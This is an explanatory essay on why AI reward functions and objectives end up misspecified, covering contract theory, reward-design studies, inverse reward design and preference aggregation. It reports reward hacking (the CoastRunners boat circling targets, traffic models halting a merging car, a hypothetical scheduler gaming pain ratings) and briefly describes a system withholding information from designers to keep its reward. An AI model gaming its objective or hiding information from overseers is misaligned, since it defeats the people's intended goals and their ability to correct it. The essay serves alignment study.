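# Sources of misspecified AI objectives other than unanticipated situations

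## Objectives, proxies and the usual explanation of why they go wrong

An AI objective is what a system's designers train or instruct it to pursue. It can be a formula, a model fitted to human judgements or a page of written rules. The designer may be one person, a team or a firm, and the members of a team may want different things. An objective is misspecified when pursuing it well produces something the designers did not want. The usual explanation is that the objective worked in every case the designers had thought of, but then a case arose that they had not anticipated. Many failures fit that explanation, but others do not, and the difference matters when repairing them.

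### Kinds of objective

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and shifts towards those that score well. The designer supplies the scores through a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action. For example, a reward function might give a robot one point for every box it carries across a room.

Other systems are trained to make predictions. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of language models, which developers train to predict the next word of a text as a substitute for responding sensibly to any prompt. They also describe a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon wanted strong candidates, but it trained the tool on the résumés of people it had already hired, so the target was resemblance to past hires. The model learned to mark down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess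 club captain".

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of chat assistants often fit one to judgements. A person, or another AI model, compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts those choices. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, set out the standard rule, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

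$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73% and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developers then use the reward model as the objective, training the assistant to earn high scores from it, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour.

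For mathematics and code, the scorer can be an ordinary program, such as a set of software tests. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a program checks the final answer and ignores how the model got there. For open-ended work, such as medical advice, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. A judge model marks which criteria a response meets, and the weighted result is the reward. The experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used more than 32,000 medical and science training prompts, each with its own rubric. It is hard to keep every criterion specific and checkable at that scale, and according to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), generic ones such as "well-organized" end up in the training set.

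Finally, an objective can be a written specification, in which designers state in plain language what the system should and should not do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists instructions, examples and constraints, along with reward functions and performance measures, as ways designers express intended behaviour.

### Proxies and misspecification

Each of these has an underlying intended objective, which is what the designers, on reflection, want the system to bring about. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for that objective. Rudner and Toner illustrate the gap with a robot that has to move a mug. Its designer wants the mug in the right place, within a certain time, with nothing broken. The robot's formula might reward distance from other objects and penalize slowness and wrong placement. The robot's behavior is distinct from both the designer's goal and the formula, and it may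 be the first sign that the formula was wrong.

Using a proxy is not in itself a fault, and next-word prediction has turned out to be a very good one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that some mismatch between the measure and the developer's goal is inevitable, and that a reward model does not remove it, because the reward model is itself an imperfect product of training. If every mismatch counted as misspecification, every system would be misspecified, so a narrower definition is more useful. Misspecification is a difference between the given and the intended objective that changes what the system does. Wang and colleagues give a related formal definition, in which a proxy reward is misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outputs. A proxy that ranks a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one is misspecified, while one that only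 doubles every score is not, because the order stays the same.

Misspecification differs from goal misgeneralization, in which the objective is correct but the system learns a different goal. In a toy example in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level instead. The fix also differs. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) removed one such fault by training on longer episodes, without changing the reward.

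### The boat that did not finish the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example of misspecification, a reinforcement learning agent that played the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the goal of the game to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

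The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The agent still scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

This is a foresight failure, meaning a misspecification that the designer would have fixed if told of the situation in advance. The researchers knew and agreed on what they wanted, and a finish line in a video game is easy to detect. If someone had described the lagoon to them beforehand, they would presumably have rewarded finishing.

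In a later account, the AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) presents the points as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn, and explains that shaping rewards can change which behaviour scores best. That is a fair account of the mechanism, though according to OpenAI the points were simply the game's existing score. After saying that its team had made a wrong assumption about the score, OpenAI draws the general lesson that it is often difficult or impossible to specify fully what an agent should do, so designers fall back on proxies that are easy to measure. This is a different explanation, because warning designers about the lagoon would not help them specify a goal they cannot fully capture.

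The literature still mostly attributes misspecified objectives to a failure of foresight. Shah and colleagues describe the commonly studied case as a specification flawed in a way that the designers "did not foresee". Even the paper that did most to draw attention to the other explanations uses the boat as an example of this one.

### The argument from incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), by a computer scientist and a scholar of law and economics, starts from a problem that economists have studied for decades. A principal, such as an employer, hires an agent and has to write a contract that aligns the agent's interests with the principal's. The ideal is a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Nobody writes such contracts, and even a promise to deliver 100 pounds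 of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

A reward function, on their account, is the same kind of document. It ought to give the right value to every combination of situation and action, and it never does. So the reasons that economists have collected for the gaps in contracts may also explain the gaps in rewards. The two authors match them in six rows:

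| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
|---|---|
| Bounded rationality: nobody can think of every contingency | Bounded rationality, which shows up as negative side effects |
| Costly thinking and drafting | Costly engineering and design |
| Non-contractibility: the parties cannot describe or prove something to whoever enforces the contract | Non-implementability: a learning problem that nobody has solved |
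| Planned renegotiation | Planned iteration on the reward |
| Planned completion by a third party if there is a dispute | Planned completion by a third party |
| Strategic behaviour | Adversarial blinding and reward preservation |

Bounded rationality is the usual explanation for misspecified objectives. One example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward did not account for vases.

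With costly engineering, by contrast, the designer could look for further contingencies and write them in, but decides that the effort is not worth it.

More effort does not solve the problem of non-implementability. The parties to a contract leave out terms that no court could observe or verify, or that they cannot word unambiguously. A designer likewise leaves out what no known technique can turn into a working reward. Economists also include terms that would be too expensive to enforce, and the two authors treat the AI version as another engineering limit on which rewards a designer can deploy. They suggest that the designer of a self-driving car can reasonably reward arriving fast without speeding or crashing, but will find it difficult to reward accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows.

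In planned iteration, the designer releases a reward expecting to revise it after learning more. Economists have shown that this can be the better choice even when a complete contract is feasible. With AI, a further question is how much damage the system might do before the revision. In contract law, planned completion by a third party means that a judge with better information fills the gap later. It is less clear what would play the judge's part for an AI system. The paper answers with the example of a human mover, who would walk around the vase even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom supply the missing term. It conjectures that AI systems will need some comparable access to norms from outside the reward.

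The last row is the weakest, as the paper acknowledges, because people keep contracts vague to gain an advantage in bargaining, and nobody bargains with a machine over its reward. The paper offers two loose parallels. In adversarial blinding, the designer deliberately hides information from the learning system. For example, one research team got a classifier to work better in a new setting by hiding from it which setting its training examples came from. In reward preservation, a system more advanced than those of 2018 that predicted a rewrite of its reward might withhold information from its designers to keep the existing one.

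Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They acknowledge that plain design errors happen but find them less interesting. In most rows of the table, the designer knows about the gap before the system runs, or at least knows that there must be one. Only the bounded rationality row clearly describes a designer who is taken by surprise.

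The argument proceeds by analogy and counts no failures, so it establishes that there are several reasons for misspecification but not how common each one is. "Unavoidable" also fits some rows better than others, because a designer who saves on engineering could have spent the money. The paper compares the reward with the welfare of all relevant humans, including users and bystanders, which is a more demanding standard than the designer's own intention. Disagreement among those humans does not get its own row, although the paper notes elsewhere that any social welfare function requires collective judgements about which values to pursue, so some people's values will lose out.

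Stanczak and colleagues, including Hadfield, have since extended the argument to large language models. They argue that developers acknowledge misspecification but largely overlook its root causes, and they name causes that have little to do with foresight: human values differ and are hard to combine into one reward signal, and collecting judgements about them is expensive.

### Origin, form and stage

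Most classifications of reward failures sort them by something other than origin, the reason the misspecification arose. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort them by form, or how the proxy differs from the true reward, using examples from traffic control. Suppose a city wants short commutes and, to limit emissions, little acceleration. A reward that includes both but gives acceleration too little weight is misweighted. A reward that measures congestion by average speed instead of average commute time has the wrong ontology, meaning it captures the concept through a different quantity. A reward that covers only the highways has the wrong scope, and pushes congestion onto local streets.

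*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) classifies misspecification by the stage of development at which the mistake enters. The mistake may be in the data, as when developers train a language model on web pages full of biases and factual errors. It may also be in the training process. For example, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, differ in whether the agent learns to ignore human interruptions, so a designer who picks the wrong one can get unwanted behaviour even if the reward is correct. Or the designer may have misjudged what the system should do in situations unlike those in training.

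Both schemes help describe a failure, but neither explains its cause. In Pan and colleagues' example, the city monitors only the highways because monitoring every road would cost too much. The reward would be the same, and so would the form of the failure, if a planner had forgotten the local streets or if a council could not agree whether quiet residential streets deserve protection from through traffic.

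Apart from failures of foresight, misspecifications have four main origins:

- The designers disagree or do not know what they want: a firm trains a single reward model on the judgements of people whose values diverge, and the scores favour one side of disputes that nobody ever resolved.
- The designers know what they want but cannot express it: engineers would like a recommender system to improve its users' well-being, which is hard to measure, so they reward clicks or viewing time.
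- The designers leave a known gap to save money or time: developers train on web text that they know to be flawed, because collecting and auditing their own would be expensive.
- The designers use a proxy that fails only under strong optimization: in a traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, a reward for average speed got sensible merging from small models, while larger ones stopped the merging car altogether so that the rest could drive faster.

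The origin of a misspecified objective matters because it determines which repairs can work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, groups AI risks by the mitigations they require, because stopping a malicious user takes different measures from correcting a faulty model. The same reasoning applies within misspecification. If the planner forgot the local streets, someone can point them out and she will add them. If she left them out to save money, pointing them out won't help, and the city needs cheaper sensors or a decision about who will put up with the traffic. If the council is divided, even sensors on every street won't settle the question it disagrees about.

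After the boat race, OpenAI suggested using human demonstrations, human feedback on the agent's runs, and a "common sense" reward inferred from many similar games. Each supplies knowledge of what people want from a boat race. So does inverse reward design, which treats the written reward only as evidence of the intended one. These methods suit a designer who has a definite intention but has conveyed it badly. If the designers have not yet agreed on an intention, the methods have nothing definite to recover.

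## Testing whether foresight would have prevented the failure

One way to tell whether a misspecification is a foresight failure is to ask what the designer would have done if someone had warned her.

Suppose that before training, a colleague describes the situation in which the system later failed, along with what the system will do there. The colleague can say that this might happen and roughly how likely it looks, but not that it certainly will. Four questions follow:

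1. Would the designer have known what she wanted in that situation? If not, the origin is disagreement or an unsettled aim.
2. Could she have expressed it or measured it? If not, the origin is a value that she could not put into the objective.
3. Would she have paid for the correction? If not, the origin is a known gap, left in to save money or time.
4. Would the corrected objective hold under a stronger optimizer, such as a larger model or a longer training run? If not, the origin is a proxy that fails only under strong optimization.

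If the answer to all four questions is yes, the failure was one of foresight. Otherwise, the first no identifies one origin of the failure and where the repair has to begin, but there may be other origins. The order matters because each question assumes a yes to the one before it. People cannot measure a goal they have not settled on, or estimate the cost of a measurement that does not exist.

Nobody has validated this test, which adapts the list of reasons that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield took from contract theory. The measurement question corresponds to their non-implementability, and four yes answers correspond to bounded rationality. The payment question covers both costly engineering and planned iteration, since a designer who means to revise the reward later is postponing the cost. The questions about disagreement and the strength of the optimizer are additions to their list.

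### A triage score taken through the questions

A hypothetical hospital builds a system to run its emergency waiting room. The system decides who sees a doctor next and when nurses check on the people still waiting. The developers train it to keep waits short for patients with high triage scores, which are based on pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs. After launch, patients with kidney stones wait six hours in agony because their steady vital signs give them low scores.

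Suppose someone had described these patients to the designers before training. The doctors might have said that danger to life always comes first, while the nurses might have said that nobody should wait six hours in severe pain while people with mild chest infections go ahead. If they could not have settled this, the failure came from their disagreement. A better pain measure would not have helped, because they had not decided how much pain should count.

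Suppose instead that the designers would have agreed on how to weigh pain against danger. They would then have needed a measure of pain. If patients' own ratings vary too much to compare, and some patients cannot speak, the designers may have had no way to include their agreed view in the score. In that case, the objective was misspecified because they could not express something they valued.

Perhaps a good measure did exist, which was to have a trained nurse reassess every patient every half hour. This would have required two more nurses per shift, and the hospital would have declined to hire them. In that case, the failure originated in a known gap.

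Finally, suppose the hospital would have hired the nurses and added their pain ratings to the score. A modestly trained system reorders the queue sensibly. A more heavily trained one learns that ratings drop shortly after a dose of painkillers and schedules the checks for those times. Recorded pain and the scores both fall while the patients keep waiting. The source of the misspecification would then be a proxy that fails only under strong optimization.

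The hospital's failure was a failure of foresight only if none of these obstacles would have stopped the designers from fixing a problem they had foreseen. Everyone would have agreed about the kidney stones, a usable pain rating was already in the records, adding it would have taken an afternoon, and the new score would have held up under harder training. The only obstacle was that the designers had not thought of patients who are in great pain but not in danger.

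### Knowing the situation and missing the consequence

The imagined colleague has to describe the system's behaviour as well as the situation, because specialists often fail to predict the behaviour from the situation. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to write a reward for an agent in a small grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger.

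Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The rewards had to work wherever the food and water were. Giving the agent one point for every step without hunger would have been enough, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added rewards or penalties meant to guide the agent along the way.

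The reward encoded the task correctly for 83% of participants when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. When the food was far away, the best policy under this reward was to stay by the water and repeatedly collect the 0.5 points for being only hungry. The agent would have had about a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on a nine-step walk to the food.

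These participants knew the goal and that the layout would vary, but most overlooked how the rewards would add up over time. About 83% ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned rewards to match, while only 30% mentioned that rewards would accumulate. The grid world is only one domain, and a very simple one. Its simplicity makes the result more worrying, because real tasks have many more consequences to overlook.

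Researchers on self-driving cars know that cars crash, yet many have written rewards that favour crashing over staying parked. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications and examined ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could compare the total reward for staying parked with the total for driving well and then crashing halfway. In seven of those nine, the drive that ended in a crash earned the higher total.

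The other two put these outcomes in the right order but tolerated far too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues looked for the chance $p$ of a safe arrival at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Here $G$ is the total reward for each outcome. If parking earns 0, arriving earns 100 and crashing earns −100, then $p$ is one half, so driving scores as well as parking even if the car crashes on half its trips. Under the strictest of the nine published rewards, driving would still have scored at least as well as parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, by the reviewers' rough estimate of those drivers' crash rate. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

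Some of these flaws may be deliberate compromises rather than failures of foresight. A researcher who learns that her reward function favours crashing over parking knows at once which she prefers, and can quickly raise the crash penalty. But Knox and colleagues also discuss a reason to keep the penalty low: if early crashes are penalised too heavily, the car may learn never to move. A researcher who kept the penalty low for that reason knowingly accepted the flaw to make training easier. Her reward function could be identical to that of a colleague who never calculated which outcome it favoured, so we can't tell the two cases apart without evidence from outside the function.

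### Evidence for each answer

Dated design documents are the best evidence of what a designer wanted and what she chose to leave out, because she wrote them before she knew the outcome. If a planning note lists pain as a factor but postpones it until next year, that is strong evidence that she knew about the gap. Unfortunately, these records are often thin. Only one of the ten driving papers fully specified its learning problem, and Knox and colleagues had to get the other details from the researchers. All eight groups that described how they had arrived at their rewards said they had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had written their latest reward by trial and error. When a designer adjusts a number until the results look right, it is hard to tell from the final number what she was trying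 to achieve with it.

An investigator can test whether the designers knew what they wanted by putting the same case to several of them separately, without telling them what the system did. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a similar exercise, in which two of its authors watched video clips of simulated robots and rated whether each robot had completed its task and whether it had done so in the way they expected, which they called naturalness. The rank correlation between the two raters was 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. This suggests that people can agree on what a system should achieve and still differ on how it should do it.

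However, the comparison is based on 24 pairs of ratings for completion and 17 for naturalness, and the two raters gave identical ratings more often for naturalness (53%) than for completion (42%). An investigator should therefore check how far apart the answers are on the disputed case, and why, before relying heavily on a single agreement figure.

Test reports help show whether a team could have measured what it wanted. If the hospital's team tried several pain measures and none matched the judgement of experienced nurses, that is good evidence that they could not have expressed what they wanted. If nobody tried, it remains unclear whether they could have.

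To answer the last question, the investigator has to train the system again. She keeps the corrected objective fixed, varies the size of the model or the length of training, and records both the score on the objective and an independent measure of the intended result. If the score keeps rising while the independent measure starts to fall, the objective no longer tracks the intended result. If both are low, the optimizer may have failed to learn, in which case the poor result is not evidence that it was too strong. Booth and colleagues found one reward under which agents spent 232,055 steps without hunger when they used one standard algorithm, but only 107 when they used another, which never learned the task.

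### How hindsight distorts the answers

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how predictable it was. It tends to make people applying this test conclude that foresight would have prevented a failure when it would not have.

After the kidney stone cases, doctors who would have argued for months beforehand may all agree that pain should have counted, and may remember having thought so. Measuring pain also looks easier than it was, because anyone can now write a rule for kidney stones, but that rule leaves the hospital no better at measuring pain in general. The corrected score may also look robust if people have tested it only against the optimizer that exposed the original fault.

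The distortion is easiest to calculate for costs. Suppose the extra nurses would have cost \$200,000 a year, and before launch there seemed to be a 2% yearly chance of a disaster costing \$5 million. The expected loss was \$100,000 a year, so the hospital would have declined on financial grounds. After the disaster, people compare \$200,000 with \$5 million and conclude that any sensible manager would have paid. The imagined colleague may therefore mention the odds of a disaster, but not whether it happened.

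Hindsight can also mislead in the other direction. An investigator who knows about the kidney stones will notice an old email that mentions pain, and may decide that the designers knew about the gap and ignored it. If the email raised one of 300 concerns, most of which came to nothing, it is weak evidence that they chose to ignore the gap. A record that someone considered this gap and chose to leave it would be stronger evidence.

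Designers have an incentive to say that nobody could have foreseen a failure, because that is more comfortable than admitting they decided not to pay to prevent it. Interviews after a failure should therefore count for less than documents written before it.

### What supplying the missing foresight can do

When the failure is one of foresight, there are two broad remedies. The system can behave cautiously in situations its designer did not consider, or the designer can find more of those situations before deployment.

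Inverse reward design is the best-known version of the cautious approach. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains it with the example of an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Alice writes a reward with only dirt paths and lawns in mind. After deployment, the robot comes across lava. Her reward was not designed for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in.

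The method treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, given the places she had in mind when she wrote it. Let $w$ be the true weights on each kind of terrain and $\tilde{w}$ the weights that Alice wrote down. The robot first works out how it would behave under $\tilde{w}$ in the training environment and counts how much of each terrain it would cross. Call these average counts $\tilde{\phi}$. It then assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour there:

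$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}}$$

The number $\beta$ stands for how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this round to give the probability of each possible set of true weights:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is what the robot believed beforehand, and $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards that Alice might have written.

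The training environment has no lava, so the lava count in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero. The formula multiplies the true weight on lava by zero, so Alice's reward is just as likely under a weight of −100 as under +100. The robot has learned about grass and dirt, but its belief about lava hasn't changed.

To plan a route, the robot then samples several sets of weights from its updated beliefs and scores each part of the route with the least favourable set. If the sampled lava weights are −10, 0 and 5, a shortcut across two lava squares scores −20, so the robot goes around the lava.

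In simulation, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava sensor and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. Both kinds of robot did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that could label squares only as grass, dirt or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. The robot using the method did worse because its inference was harder. It had to find a reward on the raw numbers that matched behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, and estimate how uncertain that reward was.

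Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The method also fails if the true reward is not among the possibilities the robot considers. The researchers expected that the robot would need to ask the designer further questions.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a system that does this during development. The system keeps a range of possible true rewards and searches a large set of simulated environments for the one where the designer's feedback would narrow that range most. The designer sees how her current reward performs there and revises it, and the cycle repeats.

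He and Dragan tested the method with 14 robotics experts, all from their own institution, on a simplified task in which a car merges into the leftmost lane. Each expert designed rewards over four rounds under three conditions. The environments were chosen by the method in one condition, at random in another, and by how hard they looked in the third, judged by how close the other cars and traffic cones were. He and Dragan then counted violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, in environments that had not been used in the design. Rewards designed with the method's suggestions led to the fewest violations on average. The most useful environments did not always look difficult. In one example, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with only two other cars.

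A simpler remedy is to let designers think about one environment at a time. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had people write a separate reward for each environment, then combined the rewards using the same kind of inference. This took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward for all environments. It also led to 69.8% less regret (the shortfall from the best achievable true reward) in new environments.

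These remedies have two limits. First, they depend on the situations that developers can generate. He and Dragan acknowledge that unanticipated failures remain if deployment differs drastically from the development environments. Second, all three methods need a definite intention to recover. In the grid-world part of Ratner and colleagues' study, participants even saw the correct route and only had to write a reward that reproduced it.

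More recent methods leave most of the work to a language model, which writes several rewards, trains a robot on each, examines the results and revises the rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six such methods, most of which trained 40 policies (learned behaviours) per search. It also tests 30 design choices, only four of which clearly helped.

Such a loop can try far more rewards than a person could, but it corrects only the faults that its feedback detects. On two tasks, walking and crawling with a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward. The two raters judged all nine unnatural. Hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. In another test, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000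 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Further revision against the same score would have been unlikely to correct these faults.

### Is every misspecification a failure of foresight?

A sceptic might say that the other origins are foresight failures too. If the hospital had foreseen everything, it would have settled its dispute early, looked for a better pain measure, hired the nurses and allowed for a cleverer scheduler. On this view, the four questions only sort the things it failed to foresee.

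Designers rarely know exactly how their objective will fail. When Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecification predictable, they mean that a designer can expect some gap between the specified objective and the intended one. Expecting a gap doesn't let her correct it, just as an author who expects a misprint somewhere in a long book can't correct it without knowing where it is.

The test tells designers exactly where the error is, but with most of the other origins, knowing this doesn't solve the problem. Doctors and nurses can know all about a patient's kidney stones and still disagree. A team with no usable measure of pain still lacks one after hearing about a patient who needed it. If these count as foresight failures, the term covers anything a perfectly informed designer would have done differently, and it doesn't help designers decide how to fix the problem.

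The objection is stronger where money is concerned, because a hospital that was certain of a disaster would have paid to prevent it. But nobody could have given it that certainty before launch. If the hospital had a fair idea of the odds and still declined to pay, it chose to accept the risk, and a better estimate of the odds would not have changed that choice.

Strong optimization is the borderline case. In the traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, larger models raised the average speed by stopping the merging car. A designer warned about this could have added a penalty for stopped cars, but a stronger model might then let the car creep forward at walking pace. She could fix that too if warned, and each later exploit in turn. Each exploit is a foresight failure on its own, but no list of warnings would prevent them all, because average speed diverges from the intended goal whenever the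 system optimizes it hard enough.

Investigators can reasonably judge the cause of a failure by what happens after the designer corrects it. If one fix holds as the model and the training run grow, she lacked a piece of information. If each fix is followed by a new exploit, she should stop collecting situations and change the proxy or limit how hard the system optimizes it. No set number of failed fixes separates the two cases, so two careful investigators could disagree about a failure that needed two or three fixes.

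## When designers disagree or do not know what they want

Suppose the hospital's doctors and nurses had known about the kidney stone patients in advance and still could not agree on how much pain should count. The developers would still have had to choose a weight for pain, because the software needs a number and leaving pain out would give it a weight of zero. The software would then have a definite objective even though the staff had never settled what they wanted.

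Several designers may each know what they want but want different things. A team may agree on a list of principles without deciding which one takes priority when two of them conflict. A single designer may not have made up her mind.

### Majority preferences that form a cycle

Three designers have to decide what a chat assistant should do when a user asks for a one-sided essay on a contested subject. It can write the essay, write it with a caveat, or refuse. Chloe would prefer it to refuse, but she finds caveats patronising, so her second choice is the essay without one.

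| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Write | Caveat | Refuse |
| Ben | Caveat | Refuse | Write |
| Chloe | Refuse | Write | Caveat |

Ana and Chloe prefer writing to adding a caveat. Ana and Ben prefer a caveat to refusing. Ben and Chloe prefer refusing to writing. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, even though each designer's preferences are consistent. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle.

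A reward model cannot represent a cycle because it gives each option one score, and if three scores are in descending order, the last cannot be higher than the first. If the developers fit a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons, all three options get the same score, since each wins half of its comparisons. An assistant trained on those scores would behave as if the designers were indifferent between the options, even though each designer has clear preferences.

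The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings escapes this kind of trouble altogether. Take at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, and look for a rule that turns any combination of their rankings into one consistent group ranking. Arrow asked for three things:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, whatever else is on offer.
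- There is no single person whose preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all three requirements.

The theorem shows that every rule breaks a requirement for some combination of rankings, which is much weaker than the claim, sometimes attributed to it, that human values cannot be combined at all. Many real combinations cause no difficulty. Majority voting works when there are only two options. It also produces no cycles when opinions line up on a single scale, say from permissive to strict, and everyone prefers options closer to their own position. The theorem also covers only rules that work from rankings. A rule could instead use how much people care, but somebody would then have to justify putting different people's feelings on a common scale.

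So designers who combine rankings have to decide which requirement to give up. If they train a reward model on pooled comparisons, the training method determines which one they give up.

### What pooled comparisons do with a dispute

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the method does. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's judgement but that the reward model never sees, such as who the rater is. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. The Borda count of an option $a$ is its average success against the others:

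$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that training scores options in the same order as their win rates. Training raises an option's score when the model predicts fewer wins for it than the raters gave it, and lowers the score when the model predicts too many. The scores settle when each option's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the option with the higher actual win rate must then have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each answer any score.

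The Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. The average values are

$$A: 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6 \qquad B: 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$$

B is far better on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher, by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$ or about 0.41 points. The comparisons, and therefore the scores, would be the same if the minority valued B at 1,000, or at 1, in which case A really would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, however many it has.

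Their example is a hypothetical assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for their studies. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which spares most users a minor inconvenience but seriously hurts the students who need the money.

Average value is not obviously the right standard either, since it can favor the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous. Disagreement distorts the result when people disagree much more about some options than about others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if the differences between raters behave like random noise, with the same distribution for every option, the reward model ranks options by average value.

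With a third option, the Borda count can also overrule the majority. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three to two, so its average win rate is 60%. B loses narrowly to A but beats C unanimously, so it averages 70% and gets the highest reward. Preference learning can therefore pass over an option that beats every other one head to head, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the known faults it inherits from the Borda rule.

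If C drops out of the comparison, A wins again, which violates Arrow's second requirement. This can easily happen by accident, since C might be just a clumsier paraphrase of B. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-duplicates of the same answer, so the winner can depend on how many versions of each answer the developers happened to sample. One repair is to give less weight to answers that have many similar ones in the sample, but then someone has to define how similar is similar enough.

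With the same five raters, a routine processing step can reverse the outcome. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers first reduce the votes on each pair of answers to a single majority label, treating the minority votes as noise. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so the assistant now learns to prefer A, even if the engineer only meant to clean the data.

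Raters who understand the rule can manipulate it. If A's three supporters falsely rank C above B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%.

There is still a decent case for choosing B. Two of the five raters put A last and nobody put B last, and the Borda count tends to favour such compromises. Critics reply that the method also favours bland answers over distinctive ones. A team could reasonably take either side, but teams usually never discuss the choice.

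Real reward models do not follow the theorem exactly, because they have to score millions of answers with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a result in which a simple linear reward model ranks two answers the wrong way round even though every rater prefers the same one. Adjusting the parameters to fit most of the comparisons can worsen the fit on a pair that everyone agrees on.

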